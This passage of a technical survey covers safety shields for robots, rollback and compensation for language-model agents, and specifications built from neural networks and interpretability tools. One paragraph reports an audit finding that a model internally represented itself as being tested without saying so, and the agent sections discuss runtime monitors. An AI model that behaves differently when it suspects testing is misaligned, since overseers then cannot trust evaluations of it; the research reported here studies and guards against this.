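For the model-based version, "enough visits" is on the order of $(H/\epsilon')^2 |S|$ for each pair of state and action, where $H$ is the horizon, $\epsilon'$ the tolerance and $|S|$ the number of states. With a horizon of 10, a tolerance of 0.001 and 100 states, that is ten billion visits per pair, not counting a constant and a logarithmic factor. This is a worst-case bound. In tests on grid worlds and other small environments, the learned versions usually met their safety targets, and most of the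 misses were in larger environments. The learned versions assume that danger becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps, as it does for a car that is already too close to stop.

### Recovery without a proof

For many robots, nobody has proved that a usefully large set of states is recoverable. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk, with a recovery policy that takes over when the body's height and tilt stray too far from an upright pose. They set this trigger by hand and trained the recovery policy, a neural network, to stabilise the robot. To measure the recovery policy's reliability, they replayed it from every state in which a trained task policy had triggered it. Their method also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions when a recovery succeeds. The last column below is for a task policy trained without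 this imitation.

| Robot | Recoveries completed, full method | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (moves in a vertical plane) | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Ant (four legs) | 91.3% | 70.4% |
| Go1 (model of a commercial quadruped) | 97.0% | 97.4% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could shift. But both Ant figures are for the same recovery policy. The task policy trained with imitation triggered it 16,366 times, with about 1,400 failures, and the other task policy triggered it 35,150 times, with about 10,400 failures. A measured recovery rate therefore depends on the states where the task policy triggers recovery, much as calibration depends on the input distribution. A proved recoverable set removes this dependence, because the backup policy succeeds from every state in the set.

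Daneshmand and colleagues suspect that the Ant's recovery policy is weak because its training penalised strong forces, though they have not tested this. The Ant took an average of 159 steps to recover, or about 8 simulated seconds, so a shield would have to predict a tumbling robot's motion for about that long.

An unreliable recovery policy can still help. On the Ant robot, the full method reduced falls during training from about 37,600 to 866. But training the recovery policy had already caused 17,723 falls, so the overall reduction is only about twofold if the policy is used for a single training run. On another robot, Walker2D, using poor recovery controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as using none. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller prevents a fall before relying on it.

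*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes a switch that calls a learned recovery policy when a learned estimate of risk is too high or too uncertain. Shithil and Liu tested it on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm inserting a USB plug. The switch reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with an earlier recovery-based method, but they state that it cannot guarantee zero violations.

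### The unproved policy

The main objection to shields is that the proof covers the backup policy and the model but not the learned policy, which is the part most likely to go wrong. Defenders can reply that this omission is deliberate. Because the proof holds for any learned policy, a team can retrain or replace the network without a new proof. The quadrotor results support this reply, since the same task network was safe in every episode with the shield and in none without it.

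The reply is convincing about the network's choices, but it makes the guarantee depend entirely on the shield's assumptions. Suppose a wet road reduces full braking from 8 to 5 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s, 32 metres from the obstacle, now needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the backup policy does exactly what the proof assumes. An engineer can assume 5 m/s² from the start, but the car then has to begin braking 45 metres from the obstacle instead of 30, even on a dry road.

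The switch also needs the distance to the obstacle, and the original braking system relies on the learned detector for it. If the detector misses the obstacle, every simulated path looks safe and the backup policy never takes over. Yun and colleagues leave requirements that depend on perception to future work.

An independent sensor such as radar would help, and so would a limit on how many frames in a row the detector can miss. If that limit is 15 frames at 30 frames per second, a car doing 20 m/s can travel 10 metres before the switch reacts. The engineer would have to raise the minimum recoverable distance on a dry road from 30 to 40 metres, and would have to derive the 15-frame limit from data.

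## Recovery when a language-model agent acts on outside systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools that edit files, send email or make payments. Its mistakes are often hard to correct because they persist in other people's records and inboxes. The timed recovery formulas and backup policies in the earlier sections assume that some action leads back to an acceptable state, as when a car that came too close to an obstacle restores its distance, but there may be no such action once an agent has sent an email.

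### Context and world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, split an agent's state at time $t$ into a pair $(E_t, W_t)$. $E_t$ is the context, the text that the model has read and written so far, including the results of its tool calls. A program can always cut the context back by deleting the end of it. $W_t$ is the state of the world outside, and whether it can go back depends on what the agent did to it. The paper sorts actions into four classes by their effect on $W$:

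| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email (then a correction), booking a ticket (then cancelling for a fee) |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

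The name "idempotent" is misleading here because the class actually contains read-only actions. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the paper's formal condition requires only this. Switching a flag on meets the condition but still changes the world.

The paper's main claim is that an agent's past actions limit its ability to adapt to a changed request, however good the model is. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the action classes, so the hard part is deciding which class an action belongs to.

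### Three tests of the inverse condition

An action $a$ is reversible if some action $a^{-1}$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}$$

Performing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ must leave every starting state as it was.

Deleting a file fails this test. Suppose the file holds draft 1 in one starting state and draft 2 in another. Deleting it makes the two states identical, so no single action can restore the right draft in both. If the tool moves the file to a recycle bin instead, the states stay different and an inverse exists. Creating a file passes only if no file of that name already exists, because otherwise the new file may overwrite the old one.

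Sending an email cannot be reversed once the recipient has read it, because the sender cannot undo what the recipient has learned. A correction adds a second email without removing the first. If the email is still in the outbox, the action can be reversed because the agent can delete it.

Whether a payment is reversible depends on what the state $W$ contains. If $W$ records only account balances and nobody charges a fee, refunding a \$1,200 payment reverses it exactly. If $W$ includes the bank's ledger, the refund adds a second entry and so doesn't restore the original state. An engineer therefore has to define what counts as state before testing for reversibility.

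Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They also show that exact restoration can be the wrong goal. In their tests on text files, restoring a saved copy erased edits a colleague had made in the meantime. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, dropping a database table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before but destroyed a row someone else had added.

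Assigning classes to real tools requires judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry puts 333 of its 536 tools in the lowest of five classes and 115 in the highest, which includes anything delivered to outsiders. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were more severe than the registry's. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change.

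### Compensation and sagas

Compensation offsets an effect without erasing it. The idea comes from databases. A database normally hides the intermediate results of a transaction until the whole transaction succeeds, which becomes impractical when one takes hours and blocks everybody else. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a series of short steps $T_1, T_2, \dots$ that each take effect immediately. Every step has a compensating step $C_i$. If the step after $T_j$ fails, the database runs

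$$T_1,\; T_2,\; \dots,\; T_j,\; C_j,\; \dots,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel and then finds the conference full would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The traveller still pays two cancellation fees, and the hotel may have turned away other guests while the room was booked.

Several designs from 2026 apply rollback and compensation to agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction whose effects, if it fails, are rolled back or compensated so that no invalid side effects remain. This cannot be guaranteed if one of the steps emailed a confidential file to the wrong person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It has designers mark each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and it requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions.

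Another approach is to delay irreversible effects. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) describes a system of the same name that holds them back until it has checked the agent's whole course of action. Until then, an email, for example, remains a draft. The delay doesn't help when the agent needs the recipient's reply to continue.

Zhai and colleagues tested compensation on a different problem, in which the user changes the request halfway through. Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates where it can and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, a language model graded the results from 1 to 5:

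| Response to the change | Average grade | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Note it and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the conflict was about as good as restarting and wasted far less work. Both fell well short of the 3.79 that the agent achieved when it knew the final request from the start.

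### When the agent does not know what it did

A compensating step depends on the agent knowing which effects occurred. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's example, a payment service charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription renewal, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, tries again and charges the customer twice.

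Each trial in the main study ran a task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents, built on two small open-weight models, completed 83.54% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation 46.72% of the time. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of trials.

The standard remedy for a lost confirmation is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. Three of the twelve tasks used services that supported such keys, and in those tasks the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. Over all twelve tasks, keys raised the recovery rate only from 42.77% to 53.49%, because half of the services had no protection against repeats. This difference was not statistically significant. Whether an agent can recover from a lost confirmation therefore depends heavily on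 the service it is using.

### EvoUndo and its recovery languages

The same four researchers also studied agents that modify their own prompts, tools and settings. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, require each modification $m$ to come with a program $w$ that saves information beforehand and a program $u$ that uses it to recover:

$$u(m(s),\, w(s)) \simeq s$$

If $m$ changes a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, the new state contains only the 60, so $w$ has to save the 30. Saving the old value avoids the problem with the deleted file, because recovery no longer relies on the changed state alone. The full version also gives $u$ a receipt for anything that $m$ newly opened, such as a network connection.

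The symbol $\simeq$ means equality on a declared list of settings, files and other items, ignoring details such as timestamps. Each modification has a contract that lists what it affects. A checker compares the contract with the changes it observes, so a modification cannot pass by leaving out an effect. Recovery is accepted only if it succeeds in at least 19 of 20 hidden test states in each of two sets. Passing is statistical evidence about those kinds of states rather than a proof.

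The language in which $w$ and $u$ are written determines what can be undone. The basic language can save and restore settings, prompts, tool registrations and routing rules. The extended language adds files, network sockets, event listeners, the order of processing steps, and sequences of recovery operations. Out of 600 tasks, a language model produced 478 modifications that improved the agent, but 197 of those failed the recovery check. A search program with privileged information could recover 48 of the 197 in the basic language and 191 in the extended one. The language model, given four attempts and brief feedback, repaired none in the basic language and 180 in the extended one.

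More detailed feedback raised the number of repairs from 0 to 38 in the basic language but lowered it from 180 to 167 in the extended language. A second model did not show this drop.

Ordinary snapshots did better than EvoUndo where both were possible. In a test of selective undo, snapshots of the affected items recovered all 300 cases when other changes touched different parts of the state, and EvoUndo recovered 243. When the changes touched the same parts, snapshots recovered 159 cases and EvoUndo recovered 131. EvoUndo is therefore more useful as a model of how to specify recovery than as a way to perform it. It also does not cover external services, and Sah and colleagues state that irreversible effects need compensation instead of undo.

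### Rewinding context and files together

AgentRewind (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, writes a note about what went wrong and resumes from there with the note added to its context.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of data files, six of them deliberately malformed. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the malformed files. An agent without checkpoints tried to recreate them but got the contents wrong. AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept the repaired library and finished the task.

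On 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4, rewinding raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a separate test, both methods started from 50 identical failed runs. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, and continuing without it rescued 8%. Removing one part at a time showed how much each contributes:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
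| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding. The restored context predates the agent's changes to the files, but the files still contain those changes.

The same mismatch can arise with anything outside the folder. AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to external services. If the agent emailed a customer after the checkpoint, the email stays sent, and the resumed agent can learn of it only from the note. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. That method keeps claims about the current state out of the notes, since restoring a checkpoint makes them stale. The opposite rule is safer for an email. The agent needs a record, kept outside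 the checkpoints, of every effect that a rewind does not undo.

### Finding a way back before acting

POLAR checks for a way back before it allows an action, as a shield does for a robot. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a hand-written table that lists how to undo each tool's effects. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating action scores less according to what it loses, and an action with an irreversible or external effect scores 0. The score of a recovery path $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

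$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete path. Three steps that score 1, 0.99 and 0.81 give an overall score of 0.81, which passes. A single step with an external effect reduces the overall score to 0.

The tests used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six models. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.351 to 0.462 for a small model but fell from 0.660 to 0.541 for the strongest model there. In the shop, it fell for five of the six models, probably because POLAR blocked irreversible returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

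The gains may not come from the recovery paths. The airline table has no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues allowed only those, POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR never carries out the recovery path or simulates the full result of the action, so the path is only as reliable as the table. A shield, by contrast, uses simulation to show that the backup policy works in the model of the machine.

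### How rarely researchers measured recovery

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works up to June 2026 on agents that keep information between tasks. They counted 269 that deal with retrieving stored information and 27 with any rollback mechanism. They found none that reported how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires.

The count of 27 works with rollback is an estimate. Two people coded a sample and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. The count also combines reverting a stored fact, compensating a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, and the last is rarer still, according to the survey. But no plausible recount would bring 27 near 269. Later in 2026, experiments with AgentRewind, EvoUndo and UndoBench did report recovery rates, mostly for files, settings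 and simulated services.

### What a specification can cover

These systems suggest a form for a recoverability requirement. Let $S$ be the declared states, $A$ the declared tools, $w_a$ what tool $a$ saves beforehand and $u_a$ its undo program:

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall a \in A:\; \neg\,\mathrm{seen}(a,s) \Rightarrow u_a(a(s),\, w_a(s)) \simeq s$$

A single failed round trip refutes this requirement, so testers can look for counterexamples in the usual way. If $\simeq$ is exact equality and nobody else changes the state, the requirement also holds for whole tasks, because undoing the steps in reverse order restores each earlier state in turn. Since the formula does not include the language model, a team can replace the model without rechecking the tools, unless the model writes the undo programs itself, as in EvoUndo.

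The guarantee covers only the effects listed in the declarations. A tool that runs arbitrary commands has no fixed effect to undo, and a file edit may trigger an automatic process that nobody listed. The condition "seen" is also hard to measure. Logs can record when an email was sent, but often not whether a colleague opened a shared folder. A cautious engineer would treat every effect outside the agent's private workspace as seen as soon as it occurs.

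For effects that others have seen, the specification can require an action instead of a restored state, such as sending a correction within an hour of detecting the error. A monitor can use the mail log to check that the correction was sent on time. Whether the correction repaired the damage depends on what the recipient did before receiving it.

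## Specifications that refer to a network's internal features

A specification for a vision system may need a predicate for whether a camera frame contains a pedestrian. No formula over pixels defines a pedestrian, and there is no record to consult, as there is when a mail log shows whether an agent sent a correction. Several research groups have proposed using a neural network to supply the predicate, either by training a second network to detect pedestrians or by reading the concept from the internal activity of the network under test.

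### A second network in the formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call the second network a specification network. Their example is a car that must slow down for stop signs, and the braking requirement has the same form. Let $p(x)$ be the braking network's confidence that frame $x$ contains an obstacle, and let $g$ be a separate network that only detects pedestrians. If the controller brakes hard above a confidence of 0.6, the requirement is

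$$\forall x:\; g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; p(x) > 0.6$$

The verifier turns both networks into constraints and searches for an image with $g(x) = \text{yes}$ and $p(x) \le 0.6$. Such an image shows that the two networks disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

A specification network can also exclude meaningless images from verification. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, usually badly if the input is unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues apply a requirement only to images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. They found that this condition made the counterexamples for handwritten digits, which had often been random noise, much more meaningful.

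Xie and colleagues built a verifier on top of Marabou and ran 2,200 tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using networks with at most 105 hidden neurons. One property required the tested network to assign the matching label whenever the specification network detected a particular digit or sign. For digits, every task that finished produced a counterexample. For traffic signs, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the verifier proved the property every time. Xie and colleagues attribute this result to the low resolution. A specification network that never detects a sign would also produce it, because the property would then hold for any tested network. An engineer should therefore check that the specification network detects real examples before relying on such a proof.

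Another property required high confidence on familiar images, and the verifier refuted it in all 2,000 tasks. A calibrated network should also fail this property if some familiar images are ambiguous.

### Which neurons fire

A predicate can also come from the tested network itself. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, use activation patterns. A pattern consists of a set $A$ of neurons that must be active, meaning that their output is positive, and a set $D$ of neurons that must be inactive. The specification for a label $c$ is

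$$\forall x:\; x \text{ follows } (A_c, D_c) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = c$$

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this because its assertions can refer to hidden values.

The small network used earlier to explain bounds, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) + 0.1$ for $x$ from −1 to 1, shows what a pattern can cover. Suppose the label is "yes" when the output is at least 0.3, which happens when $x$ is at least 0.2. The second neuron is active only when $x$ is above 0.5, where the output is always 0.6, so a verifier can prove the label "yes" for the pattern "second neuron active". When $x$ is between 0 and 0.5, only the first neuron is active, but the label changes at 0.2, so a verifier can't prove a single label for this pattern. Patterns can therefore certify "yes" only for inputs above 0.5, which are 62.5% of those labelled "yes".

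To find a pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues ran the training images of that digit through a network with four layers of 256 neurons. A neuron goes into $A$ if it is active for at least a fraction δ of the images, and into $D$ if it is active for at most 1 − δ. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it:

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (out of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
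|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every possible input that follows the pattern is labeled 1. At δ = 1, the pattern is too loose, and Marabou found counterexamples even within 0.2 of one training image.

Norm balls around the training images covered none of the test images, because two images of the same digit nearly always differ in at least one pixel by much more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 competition's benchmarks. So 84% is an advance in how much unseen data a proof can cover.

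In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the regions by removing unnecessary neurons from the patterns. Their algorithm drops one neuron at a time, uses the verifier to check whether the label still holds, and restores the neuron if the proof fails. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, this reduced the patterns from 712–751 neurons to 480–506 and raised their coverage of the test images from 70–75% to 97–99%. Their starting pattern for the digit 1 covered 70%, not 84%. Each digit took more than 700 calls to the verifier, while a version that drops random groups of neurons took about 30 and reached 93–94% coverage. For the image network VGG-19, they could only estimate patterns, because verifying them was impractical.

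High coverage alone is weak evidence that a pattern captures the digit. In the extreme case, the pattern could be the network's own output. The claim "if the network outputs 1, the predicted label is 1" is trivially true and covers every image of a 1 that the network gets right. A pattern over hidden neurons is less trivial, but it still describes the network's response rather than the digit. At δ = 0.99, the patterns for the ten digits also matched 24 test images that the dataset labels as a different digit. If the dataset's label is correct and the pattern is verified, the network provably misclassifies the image. Geng and colleagues point out that people also find many such images ambiguous.

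The greater problem for the braking network is missed pedestrians. A pedestrian in low sun may not produce the usual internal pattern, and the specification then places no requirement on the network's output.

### Concepts read through a vision-language model

Activation patterns have no names that an engineer could use in a requirement. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) get names from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors of 512 numbers, so that a picture's vector is close to the vector of a caption that fits it. The vector for the concept "metallic" is the average of the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

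To find the same concept in another network, they fit a linear map, with matrix $M$ and offset $d$, from that network's internal vectors to CLIP's. If $e(x)$ is the vector just before the network's last layer and $q_c$ is the caption vector for concept $c$, the strength of the concept in image $x$ is

$$s_c(x) = \cos\big(M e(x) + d,\; q_c\big)$$

where the cosine is largest when the two vectors point the same way. Their language, Con_spec, compares such strengths. For example, if the network predicts "truck", then "wheels" must be stronger than "wings". A braking version could allow the output "clear" only when "empty road" is stronger than "pedestrian".

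They tested this on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with ten classes and 18 concepts. The last layer is linear, and both sides of each comparison share a factor that cancels, so a solver needed at most a few seconds per specification. The calculation leaves out the lower layers of ResNet18 and CLIP's image encoder, so the solver checks a box of internal vectors, many of which may not come from any realistic image.

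The box around the vectors of all images classified as trucks contained violations. Smaller boxes, based on activation patterns, contained fewer. For trucks and cars, three of these smaller boxes had no violations of any specification, but each contained only a single point. Mangal and colleagues compare their results to local robustness proofs because the properties hold only in small regions.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

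Knowledge of a network's internals can also make a proof cheaper when the requirement already has a formula. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They proved lower bounds $b$ on the average accuracy over uniformly random inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\big[\,\mathrm{model}(t) = \max(t)\,\big] \ge b$$

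Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, but knowing how the model works allows a shorter proof. The model computes a weighted mixture of the four input numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one, so the model mostly copies the largest. Because of how this mixture behaves, the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. For example, the model is right on the input 5, 40, 12, 30 if it is right on the sequences that combine 40 and a final 30 with copies of either 5 or 12.

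| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third uses more of the mechanism, but it must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, and those assumptions can compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

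The theorem template works with any formally defined score, so it could also bound an average Brier score under a stated input distribution. It also requires a formal definition of the right answer, which is available for finding the largest of four numbers but not for recognizing a pedestrian.

### The regress objection

The engineer borrowed $g$ because nobody could formally specify what a pedestrian is, but $g$ is also a learned component, and nobody can specify when its output is correct. Checking $g$ with a third network would raise the same problem for that network.

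A proof can leave faults in $g$ undetected. If both networks miss pedestrians in low sun, $g$ never triggers the requirement in those frames, and the proof succeeds. If $g$ is unstable, changing the brightness by a single step can flip its output to "no" and exempt the frame. If the predicate is "$g$'s confidence exceeds 0.9" and $g$ is miscalibrated, the requirement may apply to a set of frames of which only 70% contain a pedestrian.

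The objection is less serious than it looks when $g$ is a separate network, because the proof then bounds the braking network's miss rate by $g$'s. A network that brakes hard whenever $g$ detects a pedestrian can miss only the pedestrians that $g$ misses, so if $g$ misses 1% of them in some city, the braking network misses at most 1% there. The braking network also brakes on empty roads at least as often as $g$ raises a false alarm. If $g$ always output "yes", the braking network would miss no pedestrians, but the car would be useless because it would always be braking hard.

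The same labelled frames could measure the braking network's miss rate directly. The proof is worth the effort mainly when that network changes, because a team can measure $g$ once and check every retrained version against it without new labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks for this purpose.

They advise training $g$ on different data, preferably with a different architecture, which makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out. A predicate read from the tested network's own internals lacks this independence. In one of Mangal and colleagues' examples, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the photograph, but classified it as a ship when given ResNet18's internal vector through the linear map.

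Defenders can also compare $g$ to a measuring instrument, which nobody expects to be perfect. Mangal and colleagues take roughly this view. They call their proofs sound only relative to the concept map, test the map on labelled images, and restrict proofs to concepts that CLIP represents well. The comparison is only partly fair, because physics limits how a radar's errors can vary between tests, while no comparable theory exists for a pedestrian detector.

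*Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) replaces the formula with a classifier trained on correct and incorrect runs of a simulated vehicle. The classifier's output becomes the specification, so its mistakes are treated as correct unless someone compares them with an independent judgement.

Verification also limits how accurate $g$ can be. A large vision model would detect pedestrians far better than a network with 105 hidden neurons, but no current verifier could prove properties of it over all images. An engineer who does without a proof can still use the large model to test the braking network or monitor it on the road.

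### What interpretability can supply now

Better predicates could come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In 2023 researchers found combinations of neurons, called features, that seemed to match human concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointing results that followed. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and a feature that supposedly meant "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to unrelated text. A proof that used such a feature would not be about the concept the feature is named after.

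The leading interpretability teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully explaining networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The Anthropic team also wants tools that can inspect internal activity now, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change in direction is a setback for proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, which depend on a detailed account of a model's mechanism.

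*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, which translates that activity into text. One language model learns to describe an internal vector in words, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented itself as being tested but did not write this down, and other methods supported the finding. A specification could use "the description mentions a test" as a predicate. But training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the regress objection applies here too.

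Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers by discarding groups of internal vectors that gave poor readings. The result is a simpler tool, a single linear map for each layer. This is closer to what a verifier can use, since Mangal and colleagues put the same kind of function into their solver. The obstacle is that the language models it reads are far larger than any network in the verification competition.

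## Requirements that resist formal statement

Some requirements remain informal even when a specification borrows concepts from a network. In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) listed specifications that are "inherently difficult to pin down" among the features that separate deep learning from ordinary programming. A requirement may lack an agreed definition, an agreed event to count, a known distribution or a complete list of faults, and the remedy depends on which of these is missing.

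### No agreed definition

The camera should report a pedestrian exactly when there is one. A frame might show a woman wheeling a bicycle, a man getting out of a parked car with one foot on the road, or a child's reflection in a shop window. Each of these could be classified differently under traffic law, under a labelling manual and by a passenger. A better sensor would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the word "pedestrian" means.

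When a term such as "pedestrian" has no formal definition, an engineer can define it by a procedure instead. For example, a frame contains a pedestrian if at least four of five trained labellers, following the third edition of a manual, say that it does. Every term in this rule is observable, so a network has a definite miss rate on frames labelled this way. But a verifier can't apply the rule to images that no labeller has seen.

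*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) recommends specifying the procedure when people cannot agree on the result, as in content moderation. The paper compares this to criminal punishment. No society has a formula for the correct sentence, but constitutions specify who may change the law and how. One of the paper's examples is WeBuildAI, a program that allocates donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the organising charity all influence its decisions, each through a model of their preferences. The labelling manual also needs rules for who may change it and how, because a network that passes now could fail under a fourth edition.

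### No settled event

Before anyone can measure the calibration of a language model that answers in free text, somebody has to decide which answers count as "correct".

Suppose a user asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (on 19 March 1932). Out of 100 sampled answers, 50 are "1932", 30 are "March 1932" and 20 are "1930". One way to estimate the model's confidence in an answer is to measure how often it gives the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counts two answers as the same if each implies the other. "March 1932" implies "1932" but not the reverse, so a strict reading of this rule gives "1932" a confidence of 0.5. Counting compatible answers as the same gives 0.8.

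Grading the answers raises the same problem. A model might give 1,000 answers with confidence 0.8, of which 650 are fully right, 200 are right but incomplete and 150 are wrong. A strict grader who accepts only the fully right answers (65%) would find the model overconfident by 0.15, while a lenient grader who also accepts the incomplete ones (85%) would find it underconfident by 0.05. Collecting more answers would not show which grader is right.

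A specification can name the grader. Let $J(q,a)$ be 1 if the grader accepts answer $a$ to question $q$, and let $c(q,a)$ be the model's confidence. The requirement is then

$$\Pr[\,J(q,a)=1 \mid c(q,a)=v\,]=v$$

This is exact, but it only requires calibration relative to $J$. If $J$ is another language model, updating $J$ can make the requirement false even though the tested model has not changed. The correction for unreliable labels described earlier does not help, because it needs the grader's error rates, which are undefined until someone decides whether "1932" is an error.

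SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI published in 2024, avoids most of this by including only questions with a single indisputable answer. Calibration on such questions is well defined, but it is weak evidence about a page of medical advice. If a page makes ten independent claims and each is right with probability 0.9, the whole page is right about 35% of the time. The number of claims also depends on who divides up the page.

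Stability under paraphrase needs a similar judgement. If $A(q)$ is the model's answer to the question $q$, a natural requirement is

$$\forall q,q':\; \mathrm{same}(q,q') \Rightarrow A(q)=A(q')$$

The chain argument against global robustness applies to sentences as well as images. For a sleeping tablet, the yes-or-no question "Can I take it with alcohol?" looks like a paraphrase of "Can I take it with a drink?", which looks like a paraphrase of "Can I take it with a drink of water?" If the judge of sameness accepts both pairs, a model that meets the requirement must give the same answer about alcohol and water, and will be wrong about one of them.

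The argument fails if every question belongs to exactly one group of questions that count as the same, but a judge that compares two questions at a time does not guarantee such groups. An engineer can write out the groups by hand, which makes the requirement easy to check but limits it to the questions on the list.

### No known distribution

A supplier might promise that a network will be calibrated next winter. The promise refers to next winter's input distribution, which nobody knows.

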